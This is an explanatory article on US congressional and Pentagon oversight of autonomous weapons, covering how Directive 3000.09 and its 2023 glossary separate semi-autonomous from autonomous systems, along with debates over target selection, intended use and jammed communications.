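# Congressional oversight of autonomous weapons and the line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems

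## Who decides which autonomous weapons need approval

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without any further human decision once a person has activated it. The Pentagon, rather than Congress, wrote the main US rules for such weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". The directive requires a few senior officials to approve certain weapons one at a time and leaves the rest to the ordinary process for developing and buying arms. Since late 2023, Congress has passed laws requiring the Pentagon to report on how it applies the directive, and in 2026 congressional committees began to debate whether the law should define which weapons need approval.

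### What the weapon does and what the person does

Finding a target means detecting things that might be worth attacking, as when a drone's camera picks out eleven vehicles on a road. Selecting means choosing which one to attack, such as the fuel truck fourth in line. Engaging means using force against it, such as firing a missile at the truck. Software can do any of these tasks. A program that only finds the vehicles and shows them to an officer, who then chooses, does not make a weapon autonomous under the directive. The *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, explains that the definitions depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how advanced the technology is. A crude device that picks its own targets can therefore count as autonomous while a sophisticated guided missile does not.

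The amount of human control varies between weapons. When a pilot marks a tank on a screen and fires a missile that steers itself to that tank, the pilot has chosen the target, so the human is "in the loop" and the directive classes the missile as semi-autonomous. When a ship's defensive gun picks out and fires on a dozen missiles seconds away while a sailor watches, ready to stop it, the human is "on the loop". A third kind of weapon is a drone that flies to a stretch of sea where jamming has cut its radio link, searches for warships of a type it can recognise, and attacks the first one it finds, with nobody watching or able to step in. The Congressional Research Service calls this "human out of the loop" or "full autonomy", and lists the ability to work without reliable communications as the expected military benefit.

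A drone with nobody aboard is unmanned, but it is not an autonomous weapon if a remote pilot chooses every target.

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that every system it covers allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define the phrase. According to the Congressional Research Service, the phrase refers to human involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not to manual control of it. In mid-2026 a department official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has "always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase, because the directive has a category for weapons that select targets with no operator in the loop, and a procedure for approving them. The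 statement is true only if it means that a person decided to use the weapon.

The public does not know whether the United States has any weapon of the last kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) said that the country was "not known" to have one in its inventory. The March 2026 edition dropped that sentence and says only that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing or has developed them. The change is not evidence that such weapons exist.

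### Directives, statutes and the tools of Congress

The Department of Defense writes the rule on which autonomous weapons need approval, applies it, grants exceptions and can rewrite it when it likes. The rule is a directive, a standing order within the department. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November 2012, and it bound the armed services, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. For weapons outside its exemptions, it required approval by two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. In cases of urgent military need, those officials could ask the deputy secretary to waive the requirements, apart from the legal review. The 2023 version changed some of the officials but kept the basic arrangement.

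Memos rank below formal department instructions. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for building AI responsibly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the director of the review contrasted the memo with a formal instruction: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day." Memos are quick to issue, however. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used a memo to reform the department's slow approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, then issued a corrected copy.

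The Department of Defense cannot amend a statute, and can waive one only where the text allows it. Congress usually legislates on defence through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), an annual law that sets most defence policy. The committees that draft the NDAA have several ways to influence that policy.

A prohibition forbids something outright. For example, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 would bar the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A funding condition holds back money until the department has done something. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, Congress limited funding for an Army project called NGC2 by half until the Pentagon delivered a report on spending plans and showed with "high assurance" that the project was secure (The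 Washington Times, 2026). The security requirement comes close to a certification. A certification requires a named official to vouch formally that a condition holds, largely so that the official can be held to it later.

The existing laws that the Congressional Research Service lists only require that Congress be informed. Under the NDAA for fiscal year 2024, the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The act for fiscal year 2026 also requires notice of any waiver under the directive. The act for fiscal year 2025 requires an annual report, through the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

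When a Pentagon official says that an autonomous weapon "needs approval", the approval comes from other executive branch officials. No known US law requires Congress to approve an individual autonomous weapon before either development or fielding. Congress can refuse to fund a programme when it votes on the defence budget, but the autonomous function is often one feature among many in a large programme. To stop a particular weapon, a committee has to learn of it in time and persuade both chambers to act, whereas the Pentagon's reviewers can stop it by withholding their approval.

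### From the first directive to the order of June 2026

The 2012 version of the directive was due to expire on 21 November 2022 unless the Department of Defense reissued it, cancelled it or certified it as current within five years. The department removed that clause when it amended the directive on 8 May 2017, and the directive stayed in force until its replacement. The change was small, but it shows how freely the department can alter its own rule.

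Before the Pentagon revised its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, many people misread it. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups seemed to imagine a stockpile of killer robots, while many people inside the department believed that the directive banned autonomous weapons altogether, which it did not. The new version, which took effect on 25 January 2023, was partly meant to clear this up. Michael Horowitz, who directed the office at the time, called the revision "not a major policy change" and told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The introduction to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), an analysis by the leader of the group that drafted the 2012 directive, describes the revision as the first major policy update since then. Both descriptions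 are fair. The document grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for officials and a working group to support the reviews, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on what the Pentagon could develop.

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI across the military and intelligence agencies. It directs the "Secretary of War" (the administration's secondary title for the secretary of defense) to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Defining Autonomy* that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The yearly cycle is new, although the five-year clause of 2012, since abandoned, was a looser attempt at regular revision.

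The memorandum does not say which weapons should need senior approval or whether the present procedure should survive. It asks that the update ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and that it follow the memorandum's general policy. That policy calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with rigorous testing. An official could cite the first passage to justify shortening the senior review, or the second to justify keeping it.

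The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026. As of early December, the department does not appear to have published a revised directive. No press report of one has surfaced, and the January 2023 version is the latest available to the public. The department may still have met the deadline, since it could have finished a revision without announcing it, and the memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters. The defence committees should be better placed to know, because the 30-day notice would apply to any change. If the department is late, no one can sue to enforce the deadline, because the memorandum states that it creates no enforceable rights.

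Because the update is delayed, there is still time to debate what it should do. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

### The drive to field weapons and the unease in Congress

Hegseth has made speed a priority. In January 2026 he said that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what its makers intend. By early July he had ordered a single manager for the department's unmanned systems, reporting directly to its top leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with "service-like authorities", roughly the powers that the Army or Navy has over its own equipment and training. His stated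 reason was that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 7 January 2027 as the date for nominating a commander of the Autonomous Warfare Command and 1 October 2027 for a first working capability, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new unified combatant command needs a statute, and the memo tells planners to confer with Congress on the proposed powers by the end of December. In principle, this gives Congress leverage. But the memo also says that if no legislation comes, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so the Pentagon expects to build at least part of the organisation without a vote. The command's stated mission is to build and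 sustain unmanned forces quickly and cheaply. Many of those machines may never select a target themselves, but building more of them faster will probably create more borderline cases for whoever has to classify them.

Independent testing may not keep up. The directive's approval before fielding depends on evidence that a weapon works under realistic conditions, and an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, judges that evidence. In February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 active programmes in one fast-track acquisition scheme, according to a GAO audit covered by Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds, Liang reports. Neither figure is specific to autonomous weapons, but approval is less reliable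 when it is based on little testing.

Most of the concern in Congress comes from Democrats. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what was going into the revised directive and had received no answer when he spoke to NOTUS. Some of the concern followed the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models in what the company calls fully autonomous weapons. Some of it is about decision-support software, which proposes targets for people to act on. The directive doesn't cover software that only advises, because it governs weapons. The use of AI to identify targets in the war with Iran came under scrutiny after American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school there.

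The Senate committee's draft would write the Pentagon's review procedure into law, but it also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies and proposes a robotics and autonomous systems command, according to Liang. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date six months after it is written. That is a fair objection to putting detailed rules in a statute, because Congress amends statutes slowly. Horowitz, who says the 2023 directive was drafted to adapt to new technology, is not especially worried about the coming update, but he sees a use for legislation that makes human decisions central to the use of force.

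A threshold, whether set in a directive or a statute, has to specify which weapons it covers and what it requires for them. It could cover every weapon with some autonomous function, only those that can select their own targets, or an even smaller group. The requirement could range from a line in an annual report to a set of signatures needed before the weapon can proceed.

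## How the Pentagon separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects its targets and autonomous if it can select them by itself. A purely semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review. The glossary in the directive's January 2023 version is enough to classify most weapons, but a few common ones remain hard to classify.

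### Autonomous weapons, supervised or not

The Department of Defense's 2023 glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage ...". The 2012 version used "human operator", but Scharre notes that dropping "human" left the core of the definition unchanged. An operator is by definition a person who operates a platform or weapon, so supervision by another program does not count as intervention by an operator.

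The definition of an autonomous weapon also covers operator-supervised weapons, which are designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before the weapon causes unacceptable damage, including when it malfunctions. These weapons still select their own targets, so they are not a middle category between autonomous and semi-autonomous.

The directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous, but summaries of it tend to blur this. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 primer applies the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to "lethal autonomous weapon systems", equates these with "full autonomy" and contrasts them with supervised weapons. Tan likewise describes three levels of autonomy. A congressional aide who worked from either summary could wrongly conclude that a supervised weapon is not autonomous. The directive has no term for an autonomous weapon that nobody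 can stop, which is roughly what most people mean by "fully autonomous".

### What counts as selecting a target

The 2023 glossary defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". The words "for engagement" distinguish selecting a target from finding one.

Suppose a drone's software labels a vehicle a fuel truck with 95 per cent confidence. If an officer sees the label, selects the truck as a target and orders the strike, the weapon is semi-autonomous. With the same image recognition and the same missile, the weapon is autonomous if the software launches whenever its confidence passes 90 per cent, because the software then selects the target.

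An operator can also select a "specific target group", which the glossary defines as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. If an officer orders an attack on six tanks that are crossing a bridge together, the weapon's software can select which of the six to hit, and therefore which crew to kill. The weapon remains semi-autonomous because it attacks only the group that the officer selected.

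A specific target group cannot be a general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank. An officer who orders a weapon to attack any tank of that model has described what to look for but left the weapon to select the tank. This definition is new in the 2023 version, and Scharre calls it the most significant clarification in the document. It sets how much autonomy a weapon can have and still be semi-autonomous.

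### What a semi-autonomous weapon can do by itself

By the glossary's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The glossary lists tasks that such a weapon can automate:

- acquiring potential targets, which means detecting them in the first place
- tracking them as they move
- identifying what they are
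- cuing them, which means bringing them to an operator's attention
- prioritising the targets that the operator has selected
- timing the shot
- homing in on a selected target in the last stage of flight

The list is open-ended, so other tasks can qualify too. The condition is that the operator keeps control over the decision to select.

A single mission could use every item. A drone finds three rocket launchers in a forest, follows them, recognises them as launchers and shows them to its operator. The operator marks all three as targets. The drone then ranks them, waits until the most dangerous one comes out from under the trees, fires a missile and steers it to the launcher. The weapon is semi-autonomous, even though marking the targets was the only decision a person made.

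The definition does not specify how long the operator must look at the image before approving a target, what the operator must know about the launchers, or how many targets one person can approve in an hour. Under the text as written, an operator who approves everything the software proposes is still selecting targets.

### Missiles that lock on after launch

A seeker is the sensor, often a radar or an infrared camera, that a missile uses to home in on its target. Some missiles lock on before launch, so the crew can check what the seeker has locked on to while the missile is still on the aircraft. Others lock on after launch. They fly towards the target's expected location, switch on the seeker near the end and home in on what it finds. On a strict reading, such a missile might be autonomous, because the seeker locks on to an object without any further human action.

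The directive avoids that result with a special clause for lock-on-after-launch missiles and "fire and forget" munitions, which need no guidance from the operator after launch. These are semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to "maximize the probability" that only the operator's chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The glossary calls the space in which the seeker can pick up a target its "acquisition basket".

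A rough example shows what the tactics have to achieve. Suppose an aircraft's crew detects an enemy frigate 100 kilometres away and fires a missile that flies at 900 kilometres an hour. The missile takes just under seven minutes to get there, and in that time a frigate moving at 55 kilometres an hour (about 30 knots) can travel 6 kilometres in any direction. Unless someone sends the missile updates in flight, its seeker must search a circle about 12 kilometres across to be sure of finding the frigate.

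The frigate is probably alone in that circle in the open ocean, but in a busy strait it might share the circle with a dozen merchant ships. The crew can update the missile's course, wait for the frigate to leave the traffic or fire from closer in. At 50 kilometres the circle is half as wide, so it covers a quarter of the area.

The missile's class thus depends on how people use it as well as how engineers built it. It is semi-autonomous if the crew fires it at the lone frigate, but it functions as an autonomous weapon if the crew fires it into the strait to hit whichever warship it meets, because no operator has selected the target.

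The clause sets no minimum probability either. It requires tactics that maximise the chance that the missile will find only the targets an operator selected, but in a crowded strait the best tactics might achieve only 60 per cent. The missile would apparently still be semi-autonomous, though a commander would have other reasons to hold fire, including the law of war.

The clause also does not limit how long the seeker can search. It refers to what is in view "when the seeker activates", which suits a missile that activates its seeker once, over one spot, but not a munition that circles for an hour with its seeker on, because new objects keep entering the view after activation.

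### The definitions as an ordered set of questions

The flowchart in the 2023 directive is little help in classifying a weapon, because one step requires officials to know already whether the weapon is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". Scharre nevertheless considers the flowchart very helpful. The services can ask a Pentagon working group whether a weapon needs review, but the group only advises.

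The definitions themselves suggest a longer sequence:

1. Does the directive apply to the weapon at all? If it does not, as with mines and munitions that an operator guides manually, the weapon gets no class.
2. What did the operator choose? An individual target or one discrete group points to a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator chose only a type of target or an area to search, the weapon is autonomous.
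3. Does the weapon have to find the chosen target after launch? If so, it stays semi-autonomous only if tactics make it as likely as possible that nothing else will be in the seeker's view.
4. Does the weapon have any other mode that its users intend to use? The most autonomous of these modes determines the class.
5. If the weapon is autonomous, can an operator stop it before it does unacceptable damage? If so, it is operator-supervised.

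### From a laser-guided bomb to a hunting drone

The directive does not apply to laser-guided bombs, because it excludes manually guided munitions and gives laser-guided ones as an example. Someone keeps a laser spot on the target, and the bomb steers towards the spot. The exclusion changes little in practice. If the directive did apply, the bomb would be semi-autonomous, because a person picks what the laser points at.

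A drone that homes in on a vehicle its operator marked is semi-autonomous, even if it loses its radio link during the final dive, because the operator has already selected the target. Tan describes early versions of the Switchblade 600 this way. They were loitering munitions, drones that can circle over an area before diving into a target. Operators piloted them for most of the flight and gave up control only for the dive, when the drone could keep pursuing the selected target without a data link.

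The drone might confuse the marked truck with a similar one that overtakes it. This malfunction would not make the drone autonomous, because the definition depends on what the weapon is meant to attack. The glossary lists decoys, jamming and unforeseen battlefield situations among the causes of failure.

If the operator instead orders the drone to attack a particular tank formation, it is still semi-autonomous, at least while the formation holds together. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan considers it unclear whether the drones could then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even within the area where the brigade sent them.

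The directive has no rule for how long a group remains a group. The most sensible test is probably whether anyone kept track of the tanks. If a sensor has followed each one since the officer chose the formation, the drones are attacking the vehicles the officer chose, but if the drones search the woods for anything that looks like the right kind of tank, they are attacking a type of vehicle. The glossary also sets no size limit, so a "formation" could be four tanks or a hundred.

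If the operator now orders the drone to attack any tank of one model within a square ten kilometres on each side, the drone is autonomous, because the glossary says that a particular model of tank does not count as a specific target group. A smaller square would lower the risk of hitting the wrong thing, but the drone would still choose which tank to attack. Nor does having a boundary make the drone semi-autonomous, since the 2023 directive requires every weapon it covers, including semi-autonomous ones, to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. Scharre points out that the geographic part of this rule is new and takes it to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits in time and space.

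The drone is harder to classify if the square contains a single tank. If reconnaissance has found that tank and the operator sends the drone to destroy it, the operator has arguably selected an individual target, and the clause on lock-on-after-launch weapons could apply. The drone might have exactly the same instructions as in the autonomous case, and only the operator's knowledge would differ.

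### Radar hunters and automatic guns

A loitering munition that attacks radars is autonomous if its operator picks only the area to patrol. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, and Tan considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The operator may know that the area contains enemy radars, but those are a class of target, and the drone attacks whichever one it detects transmitting. The classification could change if the operator had located one particular radar and loaded only that radar's signal. The directive does not specify how precise a description must be to count as selecting an individual target.

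The Pentagon's classification also depends little on how sophisticated a weapon's software is. The Harpy, a radar-hunting drone from the 1990s, counts as autonomous. In June 2025, Ukraine sent quadcopter drones against airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. According to Tan, these drones could adjust their flight paths after losing contact with their pilots, and they used computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. But operators selected the final target groups on their screens, so the Pentagon's definitions would make the drones semi-autonomous.

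An automatic ship-defence gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon if a sailor can stop it in time, and the Pentagon exempts most defensive uses of such guns from senior review. If the crew must designate each incoming missile before the gun fires, the gun is semi-autonomous in that mode.

It is unclear what counts as stopping the gun in time. Suppose the gun mistakes a friendly helicopter for a missile and needs three seconds to destroy it, while the sailor needs four seconds to notice the error and press the button. The sailor would be too late to save that helicopter, but would stop the gun from firing on another. The glossary requires a design that lets operators intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it does not define "unacceptable" or specify a reaction time. This requirement applies to the weapon's design and does not require anyone to be paying attention.

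### Weapons with more autonomy than their users want

A weapon that can switch between semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as autonomous, even if its crew always keeps it in the semi-autonomous mode. The 2023 directive's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no mode in which they "are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Scharre gives the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air-defence system as examples of weapons with several modes.

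The definitions do not clearly classify a weapon that has the ability to select its own targets when nobody plans to use that ability. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select its own targets, and semi-autonomous if it "is intended" to attack only what an operator selected, so some weapons fit both definitions. The Congressional Research Service and Tan both omit the words "is intended to" when they quote the semi-autonomous definition, which makes it seem to limit what the weapon can do.

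Tan's account of the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, shows that a weapon's classification can depend on whether it is judged by its capabilities or its use. The drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a swarm, which makes them look autonomous. Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", able to step in if something goes wrong. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must make the final call on whether to attack, so the drones are semi-autonomous in their reported use.

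Since the exemption depends on intention, the Pentagon could probably treat a drone like this as semi-autonomous if it had no plan to let the drone attack unaided. But the directive does not specify whose intention counts, and the manufacturer, the office that buys the drone and the commander who launches it might all have different plans. The directive also does not specify what must keep the unused ability switched off. A software lock or a sentence in the operating manual might satisfy it equally well, although a commander under pressure could ignore the manual much more easily. The directive does forbid combatant commanders to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval, but that rule works only if they recognise that the use or modification falls outside them.

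Outsiders have even less information for judging whether a weapon is autonomous. A 2021 UN report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya, with no data link between the operator and the drone. Some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the strikes. The missing data link would not prove that the drone was fully autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, because an operator could have selected the targets before the link ended.

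A naval mine on the seabed detonates when it senses a passing ship, without any further human decision. It would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the directive does not apply to mines. The glossary does not define "mine", which leaves the status of hybrid weapons uncertain. For example, a capsule on the seabed could listen for a submarine and release a homing torpedo at it. This capsule falls outside the directive if it is classed as a mine, but is an autonomous weapon if it is classed as an unmanned torpedo launcher.

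### What changed from the 2012 wording

In the 2012 version of the directive, the Department of Defense already separated weapons that select their own targets from weapons that attack only what a person selected. The list of tasks that a semi-autonomous weapon can automate and the clause on lock-on-after-launch munitions were almost the same as in the later version. The later version changed the term "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised", with no change in meaning.

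The 2012 version used the phrase "specific target groups" without defining it, which Scharre recalls caused "considerable confusion". An official could have argued that all the tanks of one model within a given area were a specific group, and that a drone sent to hunt them was therefore semi-autonomous. The 2023 definition rules out that argument. The 2023 version also adds a provision on weapons with several modes. Under the 2012 text, officials could more easily have classified such a weapon by its semi-autonomous mode and ignored its autonomous one.

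The definition of target selection also changed, though this attracted less notice and Scharre does not mention it in his annotations. In 2012, selection was defined as the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged". Since 2023, it has been defined as the "identification" of a target "for engagement". A determination is plainly a decision, but an identification could be either a decision or an act of recognition, which the directive allows software to perform.

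A program might pick out a truck, recommend an attack and wait for an officer to approve it. Under the 2012 wording, the officer selected the target by deciding that the attack should go ahead. Under the 2023 wording, someone could argue that the program selected it, because the program identified the truck for engagement and the officer only agreed. That reading would classify many ordinary weapons as autonomous.

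The new wording could also loosen the rule. An officer might identify a bridge as a target on Monday and leave software to determine on Thursday whether to attack it. The officer has arguably selected the bridge under the 2023 definition, but might not have under the 2012 one. The Pentagon probably intended neither result, since the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still refers to the operator's control over "the decision to select". Although the revision was partly meant to prevent misreadings, the older wording was clearer on target selection.

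The 2023 version also dropped a rule about lost communications. In 2012, the department required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if the radio link weakened or failed, the weapon would not select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. The definitions now cover some of these cases. A drone designed to select and attack targets on its own when its radio is jammed has an autonomous mode, so it loses the semi-autonomous exemption. The old rule also applied to a drone whose software might allow this behaviour even though nobody intended it. The 2023 directive addresses that danger only through general requirements to test weapons and minimise failures, including those caused by degraded communications.

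The update that the White House ordered has not appeared in public, so no definition is known to have changed in 2026. Tan's first recommendation was that the update clarify how tightly bounded a specific target group must be, including what happens to the order when the tanks scatter.

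## Where the line is disputed

Tan's scattered tanks are one of several cases in which people read the same definitions and reach different answers.

### Intended use or technical capability

Some people would classify a drone by how its users intend to operate it, others by what it is able to do. The difference matters for a drone that finds a truck, marks it on a screen and waits for an operator to press a button before attacking. A programmer could remove the wait with a small software change, and the drone would look the same from outside.

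Scharre and Horowitz (2015), who were both closely involved with the Pentagon's directive, argued in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that classifying a weapon requires looking at the doctrine and procedures for using it as well as its technical specifications. Many homing missiles will attack whatever matches their settings when the seeker switches on, so a test based only on capability would classify them all as autonomous, including those that a pilot fires at one known aircraft. Scharre and Horowitz thought that any definition that included large numbers of existing weapons was "almost certainly wrong", since the public worry was about weapons that mostly did not exist yet.

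The argument for classifying weapons by capability is that intentions can change quickly. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Gubrud (2015) called weapons that automate most of targeting and firing "nearly autonomous". If such a weapon needs a person only to say "Go", its owners could easily modify it to work without one. Tan writes that only doctrine and policy now keep some weapons semi-autonomous, and that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

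Some evidence suggests that written procedures are a poor guide to what crews do. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification failed and three people died. A mistaken decision aid and the organisation's established practice of defaulting to the automated settings both led to the failures. Crews may therefore keep a weapon in automatic mode throughout a war even if it also has a manual mode.

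A capability test requires a definition of capability. If the definition includes anything a software update could add, almost any armed drone with a camera and a decent processor is autonomous. Designers would then have less reason to build in a human decision, because the weapon would face the same review with or without it. A narrower test would count only functions already installed, even if no one has switched them on. The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), uses tests of both capability and intention. Its scope clause covers guided munitions "that are capable of automated target selection", while its exemption from senior review depends on intention.

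Software updates make the problem worse, because developers keep retraining weapons that use machine learning on new data as the enemy changes camouflage or equipment. Gregory Allen warned in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that if every retraining sent an autonomous weapon back through senior review, an already formidable process could become impossible to pass. He proposed that reviewers approve the method for producing training data and testing updates, and list in advance the new features that would require another review. Car regulators handle software updates in a similar way.

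Allen had in mind weapons that were already autonomous, but the idea would also suit the drone that waits for a button press. The Pentagon could class the drone as semi-autonomous and list removing the button press as a change that triggers review. This seems better than either pure test because it applies when the weapon's behaviour changes, though it would still depend on someone reporting the change.

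### Choosing a group or an area

Gubrud's best-known criticism is about what a person must do to select a target. Under the 2012 directive, an operator could select a target before the weapon began to look for it, so the weapon could go on what he called a hunting mission. The directive did not specify whether the operator had to identify the target by name, type, location, appearance or behaviour. It also did not specify how a weapon should choose if it found several targets but could hit only one. He asked whether the answers would become more permissive as the technology improved.

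Gubrud's main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, then entering production. A video by its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, showed the missile steering around unexpected threats, searching for an enemy fleet and picking out one ship among several, all without human contact. In December 2013 Gubrud asked officials at a Pentagon robotics contest whether the missile was an autonomous weapon, but they did not answer. John Markoff of The New York Times later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous.

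Gubrud argues against that classification on the grounds that the missile cannot perceive "the ship that the operator selected". It receives radar and infrared signals, which vary with the weather, the angle and the enemy's countermeasures, compares them with a database and computes a match score. If the score passes a threshold, the missile attacks. The designers can set the threshold high, but if they required certainty the missile would never hit anything. So when a cruise liner happens to score like a cruiser, the machine makes the fatal decision, whatever the operator intended. Gubrud would therefore call a weapon autonomous whenever it completes an attack without further human action, even if it hits the intended ship.

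Scharre and Horowitz start from what the person launching a weapon knows about its target. Their example is the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews fired it at ships they had already found, because firing it into the open ocean would have wasted a torpedo, and the homing device corrected their aim. They consider modern missiles that lock on after launch similar, because the seekers cover a limited area for a limited time. Loitering munitions are different, because the person who launches one knows only what type of target it will attack. The United States had a weapon of this kind in the 1980s, a version of the Tomahawk missile that hunted for ships, and retired it in the 1990s.

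According to Gubrud, after a series of exchanges the two also offered him a clearer definition, in which a semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that "a human has decided are to be engaged". They added that if weapons as old as the Wren counted as autonomous, the debate was "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud replied that if a person only has to nominate the target, the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous. On the Wren, he said that he was concerned with future weapons and that a treaty could list the existing ones it meant to allow.

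CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* argues instead that traditional homing munitions, including the anti-radar missiles that Ukraine uses, are automatic rather than autonomous, as are mines and proximity fuses, because they perform a fixed sequence of functions and behave predictably. But the effects of such weapons can still be unpredictable. An anti-radar missile will home in on a radar, but whether that is the intended radar depends on what else is transmitting. Scharre and Horowitz also point out that nobody has found a clear boundary between "automatic" and "autonomous" machines.

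A homing missile does make a decision under uncertainty, as Gubrud argues, but Scharre and Horowitz correctly note that a crew that has located a ship removes most of that uncertainty before firing. The remaining uncertainty depends on the size of the search area, the length of the search and the number of other ships nearby. These are matters of degree, so there is no natural point at which homing becomes hunting. The 2023 definition of a specific target group addresses part of Gubrud's criticism, because a type of target alone no longer qualifies, but it leaves open his question about priorities, since the weapon can still choose which target in the group to attack. A numerical limit on how far or how long a weapon may search would be crude, but it would make it easy to distinguish the Wren from the hunting missile.

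### When jamming cuts the link

The war in Ukraine has made the question practical. Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to a 2026 CSIS analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande. Most of these drones need a continuous radio link to a person, and they drift off course or crash when jamming, hills or distance cuts it. Remote control also requires three to six people for a single attack by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera. Both armies therefore have strong reasons to let drones complete attacks without human control.

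In terminal guidance, the operator marks a target and the drone steers itself through the last part of the flight. The drones used in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 had similar functions. Bondar and Mande report that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance were routine in Ukraine by mid-2026.

The best defence of classing drones with terminal guidance as semi-autonomous is that an operator whose drone continues to its target without a link has no less control than a gunner who has fired an artillery shell. As Scharre and Horowitz note, the ability to abort or redirect a projectile in flight is very recent.

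Unlike an artillery shell, a drone that loses its link to the operator may have to identify its target itself. Suppose a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses its link 500 metres from a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour. The drone flies alone for 18 seconds, while the truck covers 250 metres. If the camera keeps the truck in view, the operator's choice still determines what the drone hits. If the truck passes behind a barn and a truck comes out the other side, the software has to determine whether it is the same one. If the link fails at 10 kilometres, the drone flies alone for six minutes, the truck could have moved 5 kilometres, and the software may have to search for it from scratch.

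Gubrud foresaw this case and suggested that an accountable person should have to act whenever a weapon interprets its sensor data "as representing either a previously 'selected' target or a valid new target". Jamming makes that person unreachable, so a drone following this rule would have to give up the attack when it lost sight of the truck. That is a real military drawback, but a smaller one than banning terminal guidance, because the drone could still finish any attack in which it never lost track of its target. The directive's definitions do not distinguish between attacks in which the drone loses track of its target and those in which it does not.

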